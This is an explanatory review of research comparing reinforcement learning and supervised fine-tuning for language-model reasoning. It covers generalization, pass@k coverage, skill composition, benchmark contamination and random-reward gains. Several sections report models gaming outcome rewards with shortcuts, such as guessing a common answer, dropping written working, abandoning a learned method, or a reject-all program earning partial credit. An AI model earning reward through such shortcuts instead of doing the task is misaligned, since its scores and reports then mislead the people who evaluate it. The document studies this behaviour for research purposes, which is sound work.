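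### Leaving out the hardest examples

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng et al., 2026) attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to the examples it learns from. GRPO in effect skips problems that the model always or never solves, while SFT learns from every example, including those far beyond the model's ability.

Researchers called an example hard if models that work with images failed it in all eight sampled attempts. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by SFT on hard photographs alone raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7 points but lowered it by 14 points on drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects. Training on examples of medium difficulty gave a similar improvement on photographs and a small one on the artistic versions.

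They then compared the methods on a larger training set, using four tests with unfamiliar kinds of images or descriptions. Plain SFT averaged 57.6% and GRPO 59.5%. SFT without the hard examples, which made up 13.5% of the photographs, averaged 62.1%. Hard examples changed the model's weights more than the others, which may be why removing so few of them made a difference.

Most of these experiments trained only a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all the weights, as Chu and colleagues had done, plain SFT scored 28.4% on the artistic images. GRPO and SFT on medium examples both scored about 47%, so filtering the data still let SFT match GRPO but no longer put it clearly ahead.

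The tests changed the images, not the rules, so they are only indirect evidence about the card game. In that game's training data, a K counts as 10 in every hand, easy or hard. Removing the hard hands might limit the damage to the model's other abilities, but the model could still answer the remaining hands correctly without reading the rule.

### Causal questions at three model sizes

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, used a task that requires more calculation. Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables, which of them influence which others, and all the probabilities involved. The model has to work out the probability of one variable, to two decimal places, for one of three types of question:

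| Type | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Association | The grass is wet. How likely is it that it rained? |
| Intervention | Someone turns the sprinkler on. How likely is the grass to be wet? |
| Counterfactual | The grass is wet. How likely would that be if the sprinkler had been off? |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on one type of question and tested them on all three types. They left out test questions that a model could answer correctly while ignoring the observation or the intervention, which removes one obvious shortcut. The models wrote out their reasoning under RLVR but gave only the answer under the main form of SFT.

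In models with at least 7 billion parameters, RLVR did better than SFT whenever the type of question changed between training and test. When the type stayed the same, RLVR did better on association and intervention questions but not on counterfactual ones, where no method did well. After RLVR, the larger models more often worked through the variables one or two at a time instead of writing out one very large sum. On the largest intervention problems, the 7-billion-parameter model did this in 97.5% of cases, up from 40%, and the share of its solutions with errors in the derivation fell from 85% to 47.5%. Another language model classified the solutions. It agreed with a researcher on 37 of 40 checks of the method and 25 of 30 checks for errors, so the change in method is a safer finding than the drop in errors.

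The smallest model, by contrast, tried to calculate before RLVR but rarely succeeded, and afterward it mostly stated an answer without showing any calculation. On intervention questions it scored 90% when at most two variables mattered, but below 10% when more did. Four times as much training barely helped. The two-strategy model predicts this result when a language model makes so many mistakes with the procedure that guessing earns more reward. Reinforcement learning can thus teach a shortcut itself. In an experiment on theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe, models learned shortcuts under both SFT and reinforcement learning.

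### Attempts, data and the starting model

In the main comparison on the causal task, RLVR and SFT differ both in training method and in whether the model writes out its reasoning, which only RLVR uses. Lu, Zhao and colleagues therefore added a third method. They sampled 32 attempts per problem from the 7-billion-parameter model before training, kept the correct ones and trained the model to imitate them. These are the resulting model's scores on intervention questions after training on intervention questions.

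| Training | 1–2 relevant variables | 3–4 | 5–10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with written reasoning | 61.5% | 52.0% | 16.1% | 51.0% |
| SFT on answers only | 99.1% | 13.1% | 16.4% | 58.2% |
| SFT on its own correct reasoning | 96.6% | 70.3% | 21.6% | 75.8% |
| RLVR | 99.9% | 91.6% | 58.6% | 90.4% |

RLVR scored 32 points higher than answer-only SFT. About 18 of those points came from imitating written reasoning and about 15 from reinforcement learning itself. On the largest problems, nearly all the gain came from reinforcement learning. On association questions, adding written reasoning to SFT did not improve its 40.4% score, while RLVR reached 57.4%. Better data therefore can't explain all of RLVR's advantage on this task.

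Those last 15 points still reflect several differences between the methods. Under RLVR, the model keeps producing new attempts as it improves, and it learns from wrong attempts as well as right ones. The full RLVR run also used about 1.9 million attempts, compared with 256,000 for the imitation data. RLVR did not beat this stronger form of SFT in every comparison. After training on intervention questions, the model scored 39.7% on association questions with RLVR and 42.1% with imitation of its own reasoning.

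A model that learns from its own attempts may also keep more of what it already knows, because this training mostly adjusts the probabilities of text it would write anyway. Lin and colleagues tested part of this idea by adding a penalty to SFT for moving away from the original model. The penalty helped under new instructions, but varying the prompts helped more. When instructions change, the data therefore probably matter more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning. On long calculations, learning from attempts the model keeps making during training seems to have a benefit that learning from a fixed set of correct solutions does not.

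Both advantages depend on the starting model. Without further training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen did better on association and intervention questions when prompted to write out its reasoning than it did after answer-only SFT. The 3-billion-parameter version produced too few successful calculations for RLVR to build on.

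## Whether reinforcement learning adds new skills or makes old ones more reliable

The smallest Qwen model's results on the causal task suggest that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. If so, it may never add a skill that the model lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current RLVR has this limit.

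### Better at one attempt, worse at hundreds

Yue and colleagues compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

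Training can raise the share of problems a model solves in one attempt while lowering the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance on 90% of the problems and no chance on the rest. The expected share solved in one attempt rises from 1% to 81%, but the share solved within 256 attempts falls from about 92% to 90%.

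| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 81% |
| 16 | 15% | 90% |
| 64 | 47% | 90% |
| 256 | 92% | 90% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve a tenth of the problems. The base model overtakes it at about 230 attempts.

The real models showed a similar loss. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from had solved 19 of those.

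Pass@k at large k fell further as training continued. Yue and colleagues ran GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on new problems from the same source. After 450 steps, its accuracy on a single attempt had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, but its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. The fall is partly because a trained model's attempts resemble one another more than the base model's do. When the researchers made the trained model's sampling more random to match the variety of the base model's attempts, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

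Distillation, which is SFT on solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than its base model at every *k*. A model of this size can therefore learn skills that ordinary RLVR did not give it. Yue and colleagues suggest that RLVR is limited because a model's attempts stay close to what it learned in pre-training. Most text that departs from this is nonsense and earns no reward.

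They also claim that the base model can already produce all of the trained model's solutions. To test this, they sampled 16 of the trained model's solutions to each of two AIME problems. The base model assigned these solutions about the same average probability per token as its own more typical attempts. But averaging over tokens can obscure an improbable step that a solution depends on. If a single token in a 1,000-token solution had a one-in-a-million chance, perplexity, the measure they used, would rise by only about 1.4%, although the base model would almost never write that solution.

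### Lucky answers, large *k* and short training

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes after many attempts. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Over 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used for AIME, random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at least once.

The researchers checked for lucky guesses by reading the chains of thought behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was sound. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. For AIME, they first removed the problems that the base model could sometimes guess without working. The base model then had sound reasoning for five of six hard problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model had it for four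 of six. These checks make it unlikely that luck explains most of the result, but six problems are too few to compare the models on hard mathematics.

A solution that the paper prints as correct also shows how difficult such checks are. The problem concerns 900 residents, of whom 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade and all own candy hearts. Of these residents, 437 own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, and the question is how many own all four. The residents own 2,024 things in total, so the correct calculation is (2,024 − 905 − 900) / 3 = 73. The base model used the right method but wrote 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905, and it reached 73 partly by luck because the two errors cancelled out.

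Programming provides firmer evidence, because a wrong program seldom passes a full set of tests. The untrained models overtook the trained ones there too.

Another objection is that getting at least one right answer in 256 attempts has little practical value. The base model in the example above gives two or three right answers and more than 250 wrong ones, so a user needs an automatic checker to find the right ones. Yue and colleagues accept that an extremely large *k* would be meaningless, since even random text would eventually contain a solution, but they consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic.

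The choice of *k* also affects what counts as a new skill. Suppose training raises the success rate of each step of a method from 80% to 99% and changes nothing else.

| Steps in the problem | One attempt, before | 256 attempts, before | One attempt, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2% | 95% | 82% |
| 60 | 0.00015% | 0.04% | 55% |

Training made the same improvement to the reliability of each step in both problems. On the 20-step problem, this seems only to have made the model more reliable at finding an answer the base model could already find, while on the 60-step problem it seems to have created a new ability. More reliable steps can therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve, which may be how GRPO helped Zhang and colleagues' small model with problems longer than any in its training.

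Critics can also object that the training runs were short, at 450 steps compared with the 10,400 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs would change the result. Their own figures also show that reinforcement learning does not always reduce coverage. When they compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, three did slightly better than the base model at pass@256 on new problems from the training source, and all six did so on the MATH500 test. The differences were small, at most 1.2 points.

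### Problems the base model never solved

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says this evidence came from tasks on which the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. It adds that such studies often train on large, mixed collections of problems, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement.

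Their own benchmark, DELTA, is a cleaner test. One of its tasks comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory to sort robots that each carry a strip of coloured tape. The factory can remove the front piece of tape and send the robot in a direction that depends on that piece's colour, or add a piece to the end. In one family of problems, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented a text format for these factories and wrote new problems, so no model had seen either before.

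Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO did not help, because every attempt earned zero reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave each program partial credit for the share of test cases it passed. This score stopped improving after about 100 steps, and almost no program passed every test. They then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved the whole family of problems.

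By Yue and colleagues' measure, this training clearly expanded what the model could solve, but it is less clear that the model made a sudden discovery. Failure in all 12,800 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 4,000. Each training step used 768 attempts, so even a rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 correct programs during the long plateau. The two-strategy model predicts the same pattern because its gradient contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which makes learning very slow while successes are rare and faster as they become more common.

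The partial credit was essential, but it could also have rewarded a shortcut. A factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is the right answer. This may be one reason the partial score stopped rising so early. On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, the same method never produced a complete solution.

Practice on related problems could replace the partial credit. The model learned the sequence problems after training on another family of problems that also involved recognising patterns in the tape. It did not learn them after training on a similarly difficult family that involved treating the colours as digits and comparing numbers. The model seems to have needed practice with a relevant part of the method, not just with the factory format.

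Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started from the same difficulty. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem, then chose ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it never solved. They trained the model to imitate a teacher model's solutions to these 20 problems, then trained it with GRPO. They repeated this process three times.

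Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 on three mathematics tests by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, but it produced a gain of about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and a loss of about 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, so its effect on coverage depends heavily on the model.

The full method's gain does not come from reinforcement learning alone, because Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's solutions can widen coverage. The main results compare only the base model, ordinary RLVR and the full method, so they don't isolate the teacher's contribution. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts. A tight limit on output length might explain this. If so,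 the training could have raised the score just by shortening the model's answers.

In both DELTA and the curriculum study, an outcome reward helped only after partial credit, practice on a related family of problems, or a teacher's solutions had enabled the model to solve some of the problems. In the experiments with fully known training data, exposure during pre-training played the same role. Reinforcement learning can therefore turn a very rare success into a reliable skill, which may in practice be a new one, but it needs some success to start from.

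### Harder, combined and unconventional problems

Solving a new family of problems does not show how far the skill extends, so DELTA tests this with a different task, in which the model writes a program to simulate a ball bouncing inside a container. DELTA trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 basic problems of this kind. OMEGA tests the same three kinds of generalisation in mathematics, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1,000 training problems per experiment.

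| Kind | Benchmark | Training | Test | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | OMEGA | Logic puzzles at difficulty levels 1 and 2 | Logic puzzles at level 3 | From 30% to 83% |
| Exploratory | DELTA | A ball in a container, with few collisions | The same with more frequent collisions | 50–75% on easy versions, below 10% on hard ones |
| Compositional | OMEGA | Count shapes in a rotated octagon and, separately, patterns in words | Count the rectangles in a 12-sided polygon | Gains typically under 6 points |
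| Compositional | DELTA | A rotating container and, separately, a moving one | A container that rotates and moves | From near zero to 60–70% |
| Transformative | OMEGA | Find the roots of −36*x*³ + 272*x*² − 412*x* − 240 | Solve *x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* − 4 = 0 | Often 0% |
| Transformative | DELTA | A ball in a rotating container | A special start that makes the ball repeat its path | Near zero |

Exploratory gains varied by subject and shrank as the problems got harder. For greatest common factors, training at levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even when Sun and colleagues extended the training to level 4.

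The two polynomial problems show what a change of strategy involves. A model can solve the first by trying fractions until one works, and *x* = 5 does. The second has no such root. But the substitution *x* = *t* − 2/*t* turns it into

$$t^5 - \frac{32}{t^5} = 4$$

which is a quadratic equation in *t*⁵. Its solutions are *t*⁵ = 8 and *t*⁵ = −4, and both lead to the same real root, *x* ≈ 0.196. Nothing in the training problems rewards looking for a substitution, because trying fractions always works there.

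Training sometimes made a model less able to change strategy. On problems about the rank of a matrix, the untrained model solved 70% of the transformative versions, and reinforcement learning lowered this by 30 points. The one notable gain was 10 points in another category. When Sun and colleagues read the model's solutions, they found that it still used the familiar method, which happened to work on some of the simpler test problems.

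The transformative result in DELTA is harder to interpret. A program that simulates the motion correctly should work for any starting position, including one that makes the ball repeat its path. The model's programs may have been approximations that failed in special cases, which would make them shortcuts. Or small numerical errors may have grown over a long simulation. The near-zero score fits either explanation, so it is weaker evidence about creativity than the polynomial example.

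The two benchmarks differ most on composition. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. A programmer can often combine two parts of a simulation by putting the code for both in one program, whereas OMEGA's designers chose problems that can't be solved just by applying the two skills one after the other. The models and the amount of training also differed, so the comparison can't establish that programming explains the difference.

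At least one OMEGA problem can be solved without combining the skills it is meant to test. The task is to count the choices of *a*, *p* and *q* from 1 to 5 for which the curves *ax*/|*x* − 3| and *px*² + *qx* meet at least once between −10 and 10. It is meant to combine the analysis of functions with a systematic count of cases. But both curves pass through the origin whatever the numbers are, so a model that notices this can answer that all 125 choices work without using either skill.

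### Practising skills together

DELTA's model learned to combine skills after practising them separately, but other experiments suggest that this is unusual. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to apply one string-transforming function to the result of another. It suggests that including such combinations in training is important for learning new skills.

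*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compares two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained for the same number of steps, one on separate operations and the other on combined tasks. A separate operation might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might be to do that, then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

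Practice on combined tasks improved both kinds of performance. Practice on separate operations did little for combined tasks, especially when the model had to switch between inserting and deleting. The gap was widest on a task that required building several branches of a tree and then merging their results. On that task, practice on the parts left the model close to its original performance, which fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

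Part of this difference may come from GRPO, which learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts. On the tree task, every version of the model already scored close to perfect on the separate operations. Nearly all the attempts in a group would then have succeeded, so the model trained on the parts may hardly have been trained. The result is still useful to developers, because rewarding only operations that the model has mastered will waste most of the training.

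Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, found this waste in ordinary mathematics training. After 50 steps, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave only right answers to more than half of its training problems, and the share later levelled off at about 75%. Of 12,000 problems, only about 3,000 could still teach it anything. The researchers made the easy problems useful again by joining them in pairs. In one example, the model must work through three steps:

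1. Let *X* be the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3. (These are 2 and 5, so *X* is 7.)
2. *Y* is 6 less than *X*. (So *Y* is 1.)
3. Simplify 2((5*p* + *Y*) − 2*p* · 4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6*p* − 9). (With *Y* = 1, this is 16*p* − 31.)

The reward depends only on the last answer, but a wrong value for *X* makes that answer wrong too, so the reward also checks an intermediate result without a separate process reward. A shortcut that gives 7 would still pass this check.

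With the same number of training problems, training on pairs of problems raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score across six tests from 28.1% to 30.3%. A schedule that moved from single problems to pairs and then to groups of three reached 36.4%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, training on pairs alone raised the average from 29.2% to 40.7%. These scores average the accuracy of single attempts, so they can't show whether the models gained new skills or became more reliable at old ones.

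Joining problems end to end is also a simple kind of composition. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) criticise Yuan and colleagues for treating composition as no more than this. Park and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The answer shows the calculation, so a model can't get credit for a right number without a valid calculation.

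After GRPO training on puzzles with three or four numbers, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. This shows they could use familiar operations in longer expressions. To test new combinations without adding length, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle built on the pattern *A* ÷ *B* + *C*, including its four-number extensions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns.

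Before reinforcement learning, the model could already write expressions of this form, but it almost never did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with many more attempts. Reinforcement learning taught it when to use them. Choosing the right expression for a puzzle was close to a new skill, even though the model could already write the expressions, so the result does not fully support either side of the dispute.

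Some structures remained difficult. One way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model writing this from left to right has to write "8 ÷" before it has written the part that equals ⅓. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 61% of the time when its answer divided one number by an expression containing the other three, and 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another. The gap was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 80% and 91%.

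Models trained by supervised fine-tuning learned the patterns in a different order, which suggests that the difficulty comes partly from reinforcement learning, not just from the puzzles. Park and colleagues also found signs of this difficulty in formal mathematics, where a model trained by reinforcement learning favoured proofs that split the work evenly and avoided those that left the complicated part until last.

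## Shortcuts that survive reinforcement learning or come from it

On many reasoning problems, unlike in Countdown, a model can earn an outcome reward without working out the solution. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, tested this on two kinds of problem whose answer is a small number but whose full solution is longer. They generated the problems and kept only those with a single best solution, so a program could check the number and the full solution separately.

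### A length without a sequence

The first kind asks for the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the largest set of rows whose values rise from top to bottom. One procedure goes down the list and finds the length of the longest rising sequence that ends at each row. This is one more than the longest length found for any earlier row with a smaller value. Here is the paper's five-number example.

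| Row | Value | Earlier rows with smaller values | Longest rising sequence ending here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 797 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 476 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 335 | none | 1 |
| 4 | 452 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 606 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

The answer is 3, and the sequence is rows 3, 4 and 5.

A model can also get 3 without any of this. It could look for the longest unbroken run of rising neighbours, which here is the same three rows, or it could answer 3 for every list of five. Of the 120 possible orders of five different numbers, 44 have a single longest rising sequence of at least two numbers. That sequence has three numbers in 27 of the 44, so always answering 3 would be right 61% of the time. Both shortcuts fail on 335, 797, 452, 476, 606, where the longest rising sequence skips 797 and has four numbers. The rows are much harder to guess than the length, since there are ten ways to choose three rows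 out of five.

Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on lists of different lengths from those in training. The model was prompted to give the rows and the length, but the reward depended only on the length. After a few updates, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only a short answer. Its most common answer over 256 attempts was right more often than the base model's, but the model still did badly at naming the rows.

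To see what the answers depended on, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted them from simple features of the list, such as its length, its longest rising run and the number of record highs. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average answer. The R² was −0.002 for the base model and 0.74 after training.

That rise in R² is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks, because the features include several rough methods for estimating the length and would probably predict a perfect solver's answers quite well too. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the whole sequence instead, the model named the right rows far more often, yet R² was even higher, at 0.78 to 0.84. The high R² shows that the answers had become systematic. There is better evidence of a shortcut in the model's output under the earlier reward, where it got more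 lengths right while leaving out its working and failing to name the rows.

In another run, the researchers added a small bonus for writing out reasoning in the right format. The answers stayed long, and nearly all contained Python code, compared with 35% of the base model's answers. But the model did not work through the code step by step and was no better at finding the sequence, so a model can write a long chain of thought and still use a shortcut.

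### Better schedules without better sorting

The second kind of problem is to find the largest set of activities that don't overlap. The procedure is to sort the activities by finishing time, then take each one that starts after the last chosen one ends.

| Activity, in order of finishing | Time | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48–06:14 | Take |
| 1 | 06:09–07:24 | Skip, because it starts before 06:14 |
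| 2 | 07:13–08:23 | Take |
| 3 | 07:29–09:28 | Skip, because it starts before 08:23 |
| 4 | 08:24–10:18 | Take |

The reward again depended only on the number of activities, which is 3 here, but this time the full schedules improved too. The model's most common schedule was exactly right on 34% of the test problems, up from 0.4%. On 64% of the problems, at least one of 256 attempts was exactly right, up from 14%. Training therefore clearly increased the share of problems the model could solve given many attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues found a decrease on mathematics tests.

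The model's written method improved much less. It often began by listing the activities in sorted order, but the list was exactly right in only 0.43% of responses. After training on whole schedules, this rose to 2%, even though the schedule the model gave most often was now right on about 72% of problems. Errors this frequent suggest that the model was not choosing its schedule by going down its list, although an imperfect list can still lead to the right schedule if the mistakes involve activities that the model would skip anyway.

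### A rule hidden in the stories

Alam and Rastogi's model developed its own way of guessing, but in other cases the dataset contains a rule that almost always works. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found such a rule in Hi-ToM, a set of stories that test theory of mind. A typical question is where Nathan thinks that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are. Answering it properly means tracking who saw what, and who knew that they saw it. But a model can instead name the place where the beans were when Nathan, the first person in the question, left the scene. This rule gives the right answer to 99% of the questions with three or four levels of belief.

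The researchers noticed the problem because their trained model did better on these questions than on simpler ones. They then checked eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts. They asked a language model to suggest rules and tested each rule on separate questions, and they tested whether surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the right answer. Four of the eight had shortcuts.

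To see what models learn from such data, they trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM, one of the four, and tested them on new ExploreToM questions and on Hi-ToM.

| Model and test | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning with written reasoning | After reinforcement learning, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B on ExploreToM | 49.5% | 96.4% | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| 3B on Hi-ToM | 38.5% | 32.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
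| 7B on ExploreToM | 62.0% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| 7B on Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 34.2% | 35.3% | 34.0% |

All three methods gave nearly perfect scores on the training dataset, ExploreToM, and lowered the score on Hi-ToM. The two-strategy model predicts this result when a shortcut almost always earns the reward. Hi-ToM is an imperfect test, since a model that found the rule about the first person would score about 95% without understanding the story. Still, the lower scores show that what the models learned from ExploreToM did not carry over.

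On datasets that passed the check, reinforcement learning with written reasoning did better than SFT. Reinforcement learning on OpenToM raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on ToMATO, a dataset of conversations, from 67.5% to 70.4%, while SFT lowered it to 56.8%. Zhong and colleagues also edited stories so that the right answer changed, for instance by turning "like" into "dislike". These edits lowered accuracy on OpenToM from 89% to 81% for the model trained by reinforcement learning and from 83% to 66% for the SFT model.

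On OpenToM, reinforcement learning on answers without written reasoning scored 78.7%, below SFT's 83.1%, so reinforcement learning's advantage also depended on written reasoning. The SFT models were trained only on answers, and training them to imitate good written reasoning might have removed that advantage, as it did in the card game.

### A procedure that the model stops using

Reinforcement learning can also teach a procedure that the model then abandons on unfamiliar problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asked it to find several inputs that produce a given output. In the paper's shortest example, each output digit is the difference between two neighbouring input digits, and the last digit is compared with the first. To get 22 from a two-digit input, the digits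 must differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work.

Pang and Wang call this approach derivation, because the model uses the function to work out the digits. The alternative is enumeration, in which it guesses whole strings and checks each one. Enumeration works well enough here, since 16 of the 100 two-digit strings give 22, but with ten digits there are ten billion strings to try.

The model trained on 18 functions, with outputs of four to six digits and two solutions required. On six new functions of the same kind, it reached about 91% accuracy and used derivation in 85% of its responses. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder by asking for more solutions, lengthening the outputs, or using functions that change the length of the string. Accuracy stayed above 80% when they only asked for more solutions. On the other tests, the model used derivation in less than 50% of its responses, and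 on the length-changing functions its accuracy fell to 6%. In most failures, it kept guessing in a loop until it reached the output limit. Another language model classified the responses, and its labels matched the researchers' on 96 of 100.

The way the model chose between the intended method and enumeration may be a shortcut. Its internal state helped predict the choice before it had written any reasoning, even among problems with the same function, so it may have been reacting to how a problem looked before analysing the code. Enumeration itself is not quite a shortcut, because it would eventually give the right answer. The model usually solved the training problems by the intended method, so this was not reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task. The base model was not too weak either, since it learned the intended method well.

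Mixing in an equal number of problems with only one solution largely restored derivation. In these problems, the function gives a different output for every input, so a random guess at a two-digit input is right 1 time in 100, compared with 16 in 100 in the example above. Over three runs, the share of derivation on the length-changing functions rose from an average of 48% to 93%. Accuracy rose only from 5% to 22%, because the model still made many mistakes when carrying out the method.

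Pang and Wang found that variety alone did not help. When they added more functions with many solutions, so that the total matched the mixed training, the model did no better on the harder tests. When one-solution problems outnumbered many-solution problems by three to one, the model used derivation even more but was less accurate than with the equal mix. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few solutions.

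The paper also explains how a reward for the final answer can teach a method at all. Let *p*(*s*) be the model's chance of eventually succeeding from a partly written answer *s*. On average, training credits the next token with

$$A = p(s_{\text{after}}) - p(s_{\text{before}})$$

Writing "the digits must differ by 2" rules out 84 of 100 candidates. This raises the chance of success, so training credits the step even though nothing rewards it directly. Training credits shortcuts for the same reason. For example, deciding to answer 3 for every list of five numbers also raises the chance of success.

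Pang and Wang chose their base model because it showed the effect. They excluded Llama-3.1-8B from the main analysis because it reached only 27% on the familiar kind of problem, and Qwen3-4B because it reached 98% after 20 training steps. Their experiment shows that a model can stop using a procedure it has learned, but not how common this is.

### Gains from random rewards

A rising score can also mislead when it comes from a public benchmark. The best-known example is *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR rewards, reports that random rewards raised accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which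 was newer than the model.

Random rewards cannot teach a model which answers are right, so they must have brought out something the model had already learned. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the models had memorized the test problems. They gave the models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the text exactly.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
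|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the cut-off MATH-500 problems. In one case, a related Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". It continued with a question about when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, then correctly answered 7. These results are strong evidence of contamination.

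Much of the apparent gain came from the models getting used to the prompt format. The Qwen base models did much worse when the researchers put each problem in the official chat format, which sets out the text as a conversation, so starting scores measured in that format were too low. Training then raised the scores to about what the models could already achieve without the format.

To test the effect of memory, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. On these, correct rewards improved the model steadily and took it beyond what the base model could do. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The researchers conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination, not from Qwen's general mathematical ability. But long arithmetic differs from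 competition mathematics in more than novelty. A habit that helps with MATH-500 problems might be useless for evaluating a long expression to several decimal places.

*Spurious Rewards* gives a different explanation, based on GRPO's cap on the relative change in a token's probability in each update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can gain ten percentage points in one update, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Random rewards could therefore strengthen the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which seems to help Qwen with mathematics.

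Later work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that under random rewards the cap mainly changes how varied the model's attempts are. The paper argues that its training problems were not contaminated, but the test could be contaminated even if the training problems were not. *Checking the Checkers*, which calls the question open, also cites evidence that the effect of the cap is too small to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

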